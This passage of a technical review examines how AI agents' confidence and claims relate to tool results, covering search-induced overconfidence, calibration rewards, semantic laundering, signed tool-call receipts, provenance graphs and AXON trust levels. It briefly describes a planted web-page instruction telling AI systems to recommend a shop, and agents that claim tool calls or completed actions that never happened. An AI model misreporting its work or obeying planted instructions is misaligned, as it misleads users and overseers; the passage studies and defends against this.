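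The metric is the *mean confidence on incorrect predictions* (MCIP). Let $W$ be the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three configurations, and $c_i$ its stated confidence on question $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} c_i.$$

Ideally this number would be low. Because the same questions are used throughout, a change in MCIP can't come from a change in which questions the model gets wrong. The table gives MCIP, with accuracy on the whole question set in brackets.

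| Questions | No tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

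Confidence in wrong answers rose at each step with search and fell at each step with code. Xuan and colleagues report that the differences between no tool use and trained tool use are statistically significant. But the improvement with code is modest, since a model that is 88% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

They suggest that the cause is a difference in negative feedback. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error, which is evidence that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat the presence of results, or words they share with the question, as support for its answer. It may also treat the search itself as due diligence. This is plausible, but the pilot doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of subject matter, because all the search questions are factual and all the code questions are mathematical.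 If the explanation is right, code should lower confidence mainly when it fails visibly, and would give little protection against the silently altered numbers that Yang and colleagues' agents often adopted.

Search clearly made the model more overconfident in the answers it still got wrong, but it didn't necessarily worsen calibration overall. On Natural Questions, search nearly tripled accuracy. If the model without search was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 0.72. The trained search agent's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.528, so overall calibration probably improved. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives about 0.67 without search, against a measured ECE of 0.699 with it. Overconfidence in wrong answers would still affect a customer who receives a wrong price, even if the agent is right more often.

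Xuan and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, and they say it is unclear how the effect changes with scale. They cite two benchmarks for browsing agents, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, as evidence that search agents have higher calibration errors than models without tools. This supports their finding about search tools but not their finding about code tools. In their own later experiments, a 7-billion-parameter search agent had an ECE of 0.363 on Natural Questions, well below the smaller model's 0.528. The improvement seems to come from the larger model's accuracy of 61.1%. If that model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.97, no lower than the smaller model's.

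### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The proposed remedy is to train the agent with a reward that depends on both its answer and its stated confidence. The agent must end each attempt by giving its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 in a marked field, and it loses reward if the field is missing. The training algorithm generates several attempts at each question and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

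Xuan and colleagues start from a reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 for models without tools. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence as a fraction. The reward subtracts a Brier penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$R_{\text{Brier}} = Y - \lambda\,(c - Y)^2$$

The original version has $\lambda = 1$. A correct answer at confidence 0.2 earns $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and a wrong answer at 0.9 earns $-0.9^2 = -0.81$, as intended. But an agent that reports a confidence of 0 earns 0 whether it is right ($1 - 1$) or wrong ($0 - 0$), so it gains nothing from finding the correct answer.

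The problem extends to agents that report their confidence honestly. If an agent has probability $q$ of being right and reports $c = q$, its expected reward is

$$q - q(1-q)^2 - (1-q)q^2 = q^2.$$

Raising the chance of success on a hard question from 5% to 15% increases this reward by only 0.02, whereas a reward for accuracy alone would increase by 0.10. Training therefore gives the agent little incentive to improve on hard questions, and an agent that fails with low confidence loses almost no reward.

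The *margin-separated calibration reward* is designed to prevent this:

$$R_{\text{MSCR}} = Y\bigl[1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr)\bigr] - (1-Y)\,\beta_2 c^2$$

The positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the strength of the confidence terms. The correct answer with confidence 0.2 now gets a reward of $1 + 0.36\beta_1$, and the wrong one with confidence 0.9 gets $-0.81\beta_2$. Every correct answer gets at least 1 and no wrong answer gets more than 0, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. The table compares the rewards, with both constants set to 1 for illustration.

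| Reward | Correct at 0.2 | Wrong at 0.9 | Lowest for a correct answer | Highest for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.36 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 0.79 | −0.27 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Margin-separated | 1.36 | −0.81 | 1 | 0 |

A lower Brier weight also creates a margin, as the middle row shows. In fact the two remedies are closely related. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, the margin-separated reward simplifies to

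$$R_{\text{MSCR}} = (1+\beta)\left[Y - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}(c-Y)^2\right],$$

which is the Brier reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by a constant. With $\beta = 1/2$, the weight is exactly $1/3$. The constant should matter little in training, because the algorithm in its standard form rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

If the two constants differ, the reward is new, but it no longer favours honesty. The confidence that maximises the expected reward is

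$$c^* = \frac{\beta_1 q}{\beta_1 q + \beta_2(1-q)}.$$

When $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0.67. The margin-separated reward is therefore either a rescaled Brier reward or one that rewards miscalibration. Its useful part is the margin, and any $\lambda$ below 1 provides a margin.

### What the training achieved

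Xuan and colleagues trained three Qwen models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a local search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They also tested the models on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions from outside the training data. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model show the effect of each reward. The first row is for ordinary search training, which rewards only correct answers in the right format.

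| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search training | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier, $\lambda = 1$ | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

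With $\lambda = 1$, the agent became very good at detecting its own errors but made many more of them, as the $q^2$ calculation predicts. With the same reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy held steady on Natural Questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified.

The margin-separated reward cut ECE by 23% to 68% across the three models and three question sets. The largest reduction was on SimpleQA-verified, where the small model's ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. Accuracy rose for both Qwen2.5 models and fell by less than one percentage point for the Qwen3 model. The results for $\lambda = 1/3$ are often close to these, as expected given how similar the two rewards are.

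The drop in ECE is less impressive than the gain in AUROC, because a developer can also lower ECE by remapping the confidence values, without retraining. Xuan and colleagues compared the trained agent with *temperature scaling*, a standard way to soften confidence values, which lowered ECE on Natural Questions only to 0.500. But they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to data, so a fitted temperature might have lowered ECE further. AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, and softening all the values in the same way would have left it unchanged, so the trained agent must be better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

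Models trained with the margin-separated reward may still give very coarse confidence values. For the two smaller models, ECE and the Brier score differ by at most 0.003 on every question set. These measures normally differ more, but they coincide when nearly every confidence is 0 or 1, because both then equal the share of answers with the wrong extreme value. If so, the Natural Questions figures for the 3-billion-parameter model imply that it gave a confidence of 1 to about half its answers, of which about 65% were right, and a confidence of 0 to the rest, of which about 26% were right. Such confidence values are useful as a yes-or-no signal, but anyone using them as probabilities would need to correct a reported 100% to about 65%.

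The researchers also replaced the local search engine with Serper, a commercial service that returns live web results. The agents trained with the margin-separated reward remained better calibrated than those with ordinary search training, and accuracy changed by less than one point. This is encouraging because the agents had not trained on live results. However, high accuracy made a low ECE easier to achieve. Accuracy on SimpleQA-verified was now 70% to 85%, and an agent that is right 76% of the time can report 100% confidence in every answer and still have an ECE of only 0.24. The researchers also didn't plant wrong results, so the test doesn't show whether the agents would lower their confidence after a silent error.

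Training a code-using agent with the margin-separated reward also improved its calibration. On the AIME problems, however, its ECE remained higher than that of the search agents. The distinction between evidence and verification tools therefore describes how a tool changes confidence, and an agent with a verification tool can still be worse calibrated on hard problems than one with an evidence tool.

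### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents contain two easily confused kinds of rule for tool results. Rules about *authority* determine whose instructions the model should follow, while rules about *belief* concern what it should accept as true. Suppose the shop's page in the pipeline contains last year's price and a sentence telling AI systems to recommend the shop. An agent following an authority rule would not treat the sentence as a command, but it could still report the wrong price because the rule doesn't cover whether the page is accurate.

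The section "Ignore untrusted data by default" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its version of 27 October 2025, is about which instructions a model should follow, not which claims it should believe. Tool outputs have no authority by default, and any instructions in them "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow". There are exceptions, such as when a user asks a coding agent to add a feature and probably wants it to follow the project's README file. In context, the sentence "a random web page should not be trusted at all" also concerns whether to follow instructions on the page; applying it to facts would make web search pointless.

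The same section recommends that developers give the model enough information about each tool to judge its trustworthiness. The stated purpose is again mainly to help the model decide how to treat instructions and side effects, though the information could also help with accuracy.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has rules for both instructions and belief. Claude, Anthropic's model, should treat instructions in tool results, search results and documents as information, and do the same with the output of its own sub-agents. The constitution suggests that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. This distinction resembles the one between verification and evidence tools, but it depends on the quality of the source, so it would not help much with an outdated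 page from a reputable shop. The constitution adds that Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines on weighing search results of differing reliability, and that it may not publish all such guidelines.

Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith et al.) says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and should also avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". These are separate requirements. If search has inflated a model's confidence to 0.95, the model can report 0.95 sincerely and still be badly calibrated, so honest reporting alone doesn't fix the overconfidence that Xuan and colleagues measured. It would help with the conflicts that Yang and colleagues found in models' reasoning but rarely in their final answers, because the constitution also says Claude should volunteer information the user would want.

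In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks models to communicate uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when an error could have serious consequences. The document ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The margin-separated reward puts the four kinds of answer in the same order but has no separate value for giving no answer. In the *Model Spec*'s good example response to a question about the population of Paraguay, the model searches the web and gives a figure with its date and source, while in the bad one it presents an old census figure as current. For the price pipeline, this would mean telling the customer when the shop last updated its page, if the agent can find out.

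By default, though, the model should express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "if my sources are correct", and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. A program that needs a numerical confidence must therefore request one. The section on uncertainty is a *guideline*, the lowest of the document's authority levels, which context alone can override. The rule about untrusted data is at *root* level, which no developer or user can override. So a developer who wants only the price can remove the expression of doubt but not the protection against planted instructions.

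OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". These documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow it.

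## What a tool result can and cannot justify

Rules that tell a model to weigh its sources don't establish what a tool result can justify. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that agent frameworks treat how information arrived as a reason to believe it, so a guess can become evidence merely because a tool returned it. Their argument is about the design of agent software and involves no experiments.

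### Warrant and semantic laundering

The *warrant* of a claim is what justifies it. Romanchuk and Bondar define it as a pair:

$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

$O$ is the set of observations behind the claim $P$, and $I$ is the set of rules used to infer $P$ from them. In the price pipeline, the warrant for the converted price consists of the text of the product page, the exchange rate and the rule for multiplying the price by the rate.

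A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new *validated* rule, meaning one independently shown to be correct, such as a mathematical derivation. Suppose a model guesses that 391 is 17 times 23. The guess alone has no warrant. Multiplying the two numbers supplies it, but restating the guess with a longer argument does not. Romanchuk and Bondar explicitly exclude coherence, quality of argument and confidence as sufficient grounds. On this view, a model's stated confidence can't replace observations, even if it is well calibrated.

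*Semantic laundering* occurs when a weakly warranted claim passes through an interface and the system then treats it as strongly warranted, without any new observation or validated rule. It differs from hallucination because the claim may well be true. Romanchuk and Bondar compare it to the Gettier problem in philosophy, which concerns beliefs that are justified but true only by luck, as when someone reads the correct time off a stopped clock.

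### A guess that comes back as an observation

To prevent laundering, Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three classes:

| Class | What the tool does | Examples | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the outside world | Database query, sensor | Yes |
| Computation | Derives a result from existing observations | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new claims | Language model | No |

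Their main example is an agent with a tool called `risk_expert`. Its description promises an assessment of a task's risk, but its code only calls another language model. A run goes like this:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent's model decides to call `risk_expert`.
2. The tool sends the task to a larger model and asks it to assess the risk.
3. The larger model answers, say, "High risk". Neither model has looked anything up.
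4. The program that runs the agent adds this answer to the context as a tool result, exactly as it would add a database record.
5. The agent's model recommends an action on that basis.

The laundering happens when the program files the answer as a tool result, because nothing in the context then shows that a model made it up. In a shorter example, a model in a medical tool suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The system stores the diagnosis as an observation but drops the 0.65 at the interface, as most of the MCP clients described earlier would. The agent may then state the diagnosis as certain.

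The remedy is to declare a class for every tool and keep the output of generators out of the set of observations. Romanchuk and Bondar's code sketch of this rates a confirmed result from an observer "strong" and everything else "weak". This contradicts their own definition, since a correct computation is also rated weak. The rule depends mostly on the tool's class, although they call it "content-based". They don't specify how a result becomes "confirmed", which is the hard part when the result is a price on a web page.

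### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar's central result is a theorem of "inevitable self-licensing". It has three assumptions:

1. The architecture treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as claims of the same type, and handles them interchangeably.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the class of the tool.
3. It gives each claim a status (assert, assert conditionally or refuse), and claims generated by language models may influence that status.

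In the proof sketch, the agent's model produces a claim $p_1$, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns $p_2$. By the second assumption, $p_2$ counts as an observation, and by the third, it helps to determine the status of $p_1$. But $p_2$ is also only a model's claim, so it has helped to certify a claim of its own type. From this, Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable.

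Calling self-certification "inevitable" in an untyped architecture is too strong. An agent whose only tool is a thermometer can satisfy all three assumptions, but the proof doesn't apply to it because there is no second model. The proof does show that an untyped architecture can't rule out self-certification, because it doesn't record the information needed to block it. That is still a defect, and declaring each tool's class is an easy way to fix it.

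The proof has a more serious gap. It shows that $p_2$ influenced the status of $p_1$, but influence alone does not make a justification circular. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it, and the theorem needs the same distinction. A second doctor's opinion is the same type of thing as the first doctor's, and it can still be well worth having. The justification becomes circular if the second doctor only reads the first one's letter and signs it.

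Romanchuk and Bondar close this gap by stipulating that any two language models count as the same "epistemic process", regardless of what each model learned. From this they derive that using one model to judge another is "structurally unsound" without typing, and that a better judge doesn't help. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because whether a second model's verdict is evidence depends on how its errors relate to the first model's, which we can measure.

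### What a second model's verdict is worth

Suppose the agent's claim has a probability of 0.30 of being true. A second model checks it, and its verdict is right 90% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. If it approves the claim, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.30}{0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.70} \approx 0.79.$$

If it rejects the claim, the probability falls to about 0.05. Either verdict is highly informative, although it adds no warrant by Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions.

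Now suppose that the second model merely repeats the first. It then approves every claim it gets, true or false, and the probability stays where it was:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.30}{1 \times 0.30 + 1 \times 0.70} = 0.30.$$

Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the 90% is itself based on observations, because somebody must have compared the judge's verdicts with known answers to get it. The point is fair, because without such a test nobody can say whether 0.79 or 0.30 is the right figure.

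Real judges fall between these two cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

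They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found an average correlation of 0.25 between errors in the models' text outputs. Suppose that both models in the example accept 10% of false claims. With $\rho = 0.25$, both accept 3.25% of them, so the second model approves 32.5% of the false claims that the first has already accepted. If it still approves 90% of the true ones, its approval is worth much less:

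| Second model | Approves true claims | Approves the first model's false claims | Probability after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Error correlation of 0.25 | 90% | 32.5% | 0.54 |
| Repeats the first model | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

Even 0.54 may be optimistic, because the models in this study judged fixed claims separately. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another wrote.

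Picking a judge from a different model family helps only a little, and the judge's accuracy matters at least as much as its family. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, the verdicts of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 within a family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activations.

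*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also gives older evidence of shared mistakes. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the grader's own company. The problem the theorem describes is therefore real, but its severity varies.

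### Stale databases, wrong code and copied pages

The two trusted classes of tool also deserve more suspicion than Romanchuk and Bondar give them. A database query returns what someone recorded, as of the time they recorded it, although Romanchuk and Bondar write that it returns the actual state of the world. The research APIs that silently ignored a misnamed filter also count as observers in this scheme.

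It helps to state exactly what a tool result justifies. A search result can justify the claim that a shop's page listed a certain price when the tool read it. The claim that the product costs that much also needs evidence that the page is current, such as a recent modification date.

Computation has a similar problem. A calculator applies validated rules, but a code interpreter is partly a generator, because it usually runs a program that the model has just written and nobody has validated. If the model divides by the exchange rate when it should multiply, the interpreter will produce the same wrong price every time.

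A follow-up proposal, *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), would cryptographically certify data sources, but not the content of the data. An agent could then distinguish the shop's own records from a model's guess. The outdated page would still pass because it comes from the shop.

Copied evidence is another weak spot. For Romanchuk and Bondar, one warrant is stronger than another if it includes all of the other's observations and more. Read literally, this means that five pages repeating one forum post support a claim better than the post alone. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models make this mistake, using 100 scenarios about invented facts, such as the founding date of a place called Veramoor. In each, several pages state the same value, but all trace back to one weak source, such as an anonymous post whose writer admits to guessing. In 96 matched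 controls, at least two independent primary records support the value.

Seven of the twelve models presented the weakly supported value as established in 29% to 96% of the scenarios. The other five did so in at most 5% and accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they weren't indiscriminately cautious. But two of these five, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, mostly reacted to the wording of the original source. When every page had the same neutral style and only the citations varied, both models accepted most of the claims with a single origin.

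The most useful result is that a correct judgment can be lost when one model passes a claim to another in prose. GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary cut this to 3. The form of the information also matters. The model with the highest error rate still called the claim established in 22 of 30 scenarios when it received the full citation graph, but in none when it received the conclusion drawn from the graph.

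These labels worked far better than Yang and colleagues' reliability ratings for search results, which barely changed what agents did. One likely reason is that Jiao and colleagues supplied a verdict on the claim itself, whereas a model given a rating of 0.10 has to work out what to do. Jiao and colleagues' test is also easier to pass, because an answer that repeats the doubtful value with a hedge counts as a success.

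### Receipts for tool calls

Another way to keep a claim tied to its evidence is to record every tool call and check the agent's answer against the record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that does this. The program that runs the agent executes each call and stores a *receipt* with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as a sender or a price. The receipt also holds hashes of the input and output, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.

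The check has six stages:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The program runs the tool and creates the receipt.
3. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID, with an instruction to tag its claims.
4. The model answers and tags each claim with a type of source and the receipt it relies on.
5. A checker compares the claims with the receipts.
6. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" down to "Ungrounded".

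The types of source come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, and the checker tests each one differently. For "Alice sent you 3 emails", a direct report, it compares the number with the receipt. For "Alice seems worried", an inference, it only confirms that emails from Alice exist. For "there are no emails", it requires the receipt to show zero results.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic answers in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error:

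| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of clean answers and less than 15 milliseconds of delay. The 91% doesn't match the table, where each type of error has 200 cases, so the overall rate should be the plain average, 87%. The printed signature formula also omits the number of results and the extracted facts, which the checker relies on most. One could recover both from the raw output, whose hash the signature covers.

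Answers marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from errors in the tool output. That figure depends on how often the simulated tools were wrong. If a real search tool returned an outdated price in 10% of calls and the agent copied every price faithfully, at most 90% of the "Fully Verified" prices would be right. Basu acknowledges that a tool still gets a valid receipt when it returns wrong data. A receipt proves only that a call happened and what it returned, so it can expose an agent that misreports its tools' output but not a silent tool error that the agent repeats accurately.

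Performance can also be much worse on live traces than on a prepared benchmark. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system that signs tool-call receipts in a separate process between the agent and its MCP servers, then checks for claims of completed actions that no successful call supports. The system was right on 93.2% of 250 benchmark cases but only 76.7% of 60 live ones. In the live cases, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 13 of 34 sound answers. Seven of those false alarms came from sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed".

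Maxwell also merges copied web pages before counting them as sources. This worked on every set of lightly edited copies, on 40% of the sets with about 30% of the wording changed, and on none of the sets with moderate restructuring. It would probably miss claims repeated in new wording, like those in LaunderBench.

A receipt signed by the agent's own runtime is only as reliable as that runtime, so *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign it instead. This protects against a faulty or dishonest operator, but a shop with an outdated database would still unknowingly sign last year's price. Figuera also concedes that services have little reason to issue such receipts yet.

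### Typed provenance graphs

A receipt covers one call. An agent that keeps memories across sessions also has to track what happens to a claim after it has summarised, stored and retrieved it several times. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose a *typed provenance graph* for this. Each node is a piece of evidence or a claim, with a role, a period of validity and a list of who may see it. Links run from each node to the claims that depend on it. The roles fall into three groups:

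| Group | Roles |
|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation, interpretation of a memory, recorded belief |
| Unverified | Model's prior knowledge, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis |

The key rule is that a claim cannot take a grounded role if it depends directly on an unverified node. A model's guess can enter the graph as a hypothesis, but retrieving and summarising it cannot turn it into an observed event. This blocks the laundering in the `risk_expert` example, because the system no longer accepts every tool result as an observation.

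The graph also deals with copies. Let $R_u$ and $R_v$ be the sets of recognised original sources behind two claims $u$ and $v$. The claims count as independent only if neither set is empty and

$$R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing.$$

Five pages that trace back to one forum post therefore count as one source. This works only if the graph contains the links, because a page that copies the post without citing it would look like an original source.

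Before the agent makes a statement, a program checks whether the graph supports it. The result is "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", with flags for conflicting, outdated or withheld evidence. If someone withdraws a source, a claim that relied on it stays supported only if another complete set of evidence remains. The price pipeline lacks a flag for outdated evidence and could use this one, but someone would have to decide how long a price stays valid.

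He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases that they wrote themselves. The system blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe claims and passed all five sound ones. A simpler rule that labelled each item's source without tracing its origins let through 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. These results show that the program follows its rules on structured input. The tests did not involve a language model, and the software neither extracts claims from ordinary text nor traverses a full provenance graph.

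The system also covers only claims about the agent, its user and people or things they have a relationship with. It covers "the agent read this price on the shop's page yesterday" but not "the product costs this much". He and Yu state that a "supported" claim isn't necessarily true and an unsupported one isn't necessarily false.

Building such a graph from real conversations may be the harder task. In LaunderBench, GPT-4o correctly classified every step of a chain of reports written as prose, but its accuracy fell to 25% by the sixth step when Jiao and colleagues listed the same links explicitly. A model that makes such errors can't reliably assign the roles the rules depend on. The whole process also lacks a standard test, since none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that Wang and colleagues catalogue evaluates the complete provenance chain.

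## Attaching trust levels to tools and values

The provenance graph from He and Yu traces each claim back to its sources, which takes a lot of bookkeeping. A simpler scheme gives each tool a *trust level*, such as "speculate" or "know". Ordinary program code then works out the level of everything computed from that tool's results. The model doesn't have to judge anything, but the scheme is only as good as the levels and the rules for combining them.

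### How labels combine

Most such schemes rest on a *lattice*, a set of labels with an order. Any two labels in it have a highest label that is below or equal to both, called their *meet*, and a lowest label that is above or equal to both, called their *join*. The simplest lattice is a ladder. AXON, the language for directing language models, has a ladder with four levels:

$$\text{doubt} \sqsubseteq \text{speculate} \sqsubseteq \text{believe} \sqsubseteq \text{know}$$

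On a ladder, the meet is the lower of the two labels. If a price has the label "speculate" and an exchange rate has "believe", the converted price gets "speculate".

Other lattices have some labels that can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a label is a set of warning marks, with U for untrusted and S for secret. A web page carries {U} and a customer's bank balance carries {S}, and neither label is higher than the other. A sentence that draws on both carries their join, {U, S}. Security systems usually order labels by how many restrictions they impose and combine them with the join, whereas a ladder of trust uses the meet. Both methods make a result at least as suspect as every input.

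Software can apply the labels before a program runs or while it runs. A compiler checks the program beforehand, using the labels that developers declared. AXON's compiler, for instance, has types such as `FactualClaim`, `CitedFact` and `Opinion`, and a step that needs a factual claim accepts a cited fact but never an opinion. A runtime, the software that executes the program, can store a label next to each value and compute a new one at every operation. The compiler's check covers every possible run, but only a runtime can take into account what a tool returned.

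### Levels, effects and caps

AXON is a single project's design, and Ricardo Velit is its only listed author. Versions up to 4.10.0 were open source, but AXON has since become proprietary.

Each tool in an AXON program declares its *effects*, meaning what it does besides computing a result, together with a trust level. Each level sets a cap on confidence, which appears as a constant in the source code of version 2.11.0. The documentation's own example tools would get these caps:

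| Tool | Declared effect | Level | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | `network` | speculate | 0.80 |
| Database query | `io` (input or output) | believe | 0.95 |
| Calculator | `pure` (no side effects) | know | 0.99 |

The remaining level, "doubt", has a cap of 0.50. When a value with confidence $c$ passes through a tool with cap $k$, the new confidence is

$$c' = \min(c, k).$$

A web search therefore reduces a confidence of 0.97 to 0.80. A calculator leaves a confidence of 0.30 unchanged because an exact calculation doesn't make a doubtful input more reliable. A chain of tools has all the effects of its component tools and the lowest of their trust levels. Whether taking the minimum is also a valid way to combine probabilities is a separate question.

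### The price pipeline with trust levels

In the price pipeline, the search has the level "speculate", so the price gets a confidence of at most 0.80. The calculator has the level "know", but the chain takes the lower of the two levels, so the converted amount is also "speculate", with a confidence of at most 0.80. This fixes a problem with plain tool returns, where nothing in the calculator's output shows that the price behind it was doubtful.

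The code that reports these values doesn't fully follow the rule. In version 2.11.0, the function that collects the confidence records for a run gives every tool the same starting confidence, normally 1.0. One of AXON's tests runs a web search followed by an exact lookup, and passes only if their separate records are 0.80 and 0.99. In the price pipeline, the calculator would likewise get a record of 0.99 for an amount it computed from last year's price, so anyone who read only the last record would be misled.

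This looks fixable. A comment in the code allows for passing in a running confidence if one exists. AXON also has a separate data type that stores a value's certainty and how it was derived, with a function for combining two such values. But the default records describe each tool on its own, not the value the customer gets.

If a tool has no declared trust level, the function produces no record for it, so the least documented tools have no cap. Treating a missing level as "doubt" would be safer.

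### What the levels measure

Comments in AXON's code justify the caps of 0.50 and 0.80 by their agreement with thresholds elsewhere in the program, and the cap of 0.99 by the principle that nothing derived through a tool is completely certain. None of these caps comes from the tools' success rates, so there is no reason to expect them to be calibrated.

Suppose a developer checks 100 search results and 100 database results, and finds that 70 and 90 are right. The caps of 0.80 and 0.95 then have an expected calibration error of

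$$0.5 \times |0.70 - 0.80| + 0.5 \times |0.90 - 0.95| = 0.075.$$

The developer can remove this error by replacing the caps with the measured rates. Even a hundred checks per tool would be informative, since the 95% interval for the search tool's success rate is about 60% to 78%, which excludes 0.80. The rates would still depend on the questions, because a search engine may be better at finding capital cities than prices.

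However, measured rates would not help find the wrong results. The AUROC across all 200 results is about 0.66 with either set of numbers, because both rank the database above the search. Among the search results alone, the AUROC is 0.5 because they all have the same confidence.

The function that computes the confidence receives the declared effects, the tool's name, the incoming confidence and, if there is one, the declared type of the output. It doesn't receive the tool's result, so a fresh price and an outdated one get the same number. With a starting confidence of 1.0, AXON could report 0.80 for the search before the search has run.

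This also limits what a program can do with the number. One of AXON's examples calls a payment service with the level "speculate" and then retries a later step if confidence is below 0.9. If the test used the capped value, every payment would meet that condition. With a threshold of 0.8 and a starting confidence of 1.0, no payment would. Acting on a label helps only if the label differs between good and bad results. Letting program code do so is still a good idea in principle, since Yang and colleagues found that models barely react to reliability labels on their own.

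*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, makes a similar objection to fixed permissions. An agent's permissions stay the same during a run, while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. The survey proposes comparing the current trust in an agent with the risk of the action it is about to take. The same reasoning suggests that a tool's fixed trust level should be only a starting point, which the program adjusts using evidence such as the date on a page.

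### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Developers can also let AXON choose a level automatically from a function's effects:

| Effects of the function | Level |
|---|---|
| No `io`, `network` or `random` | know |
| `network` | speculate |
| `random` | doubt |
| Otherwise | believe |

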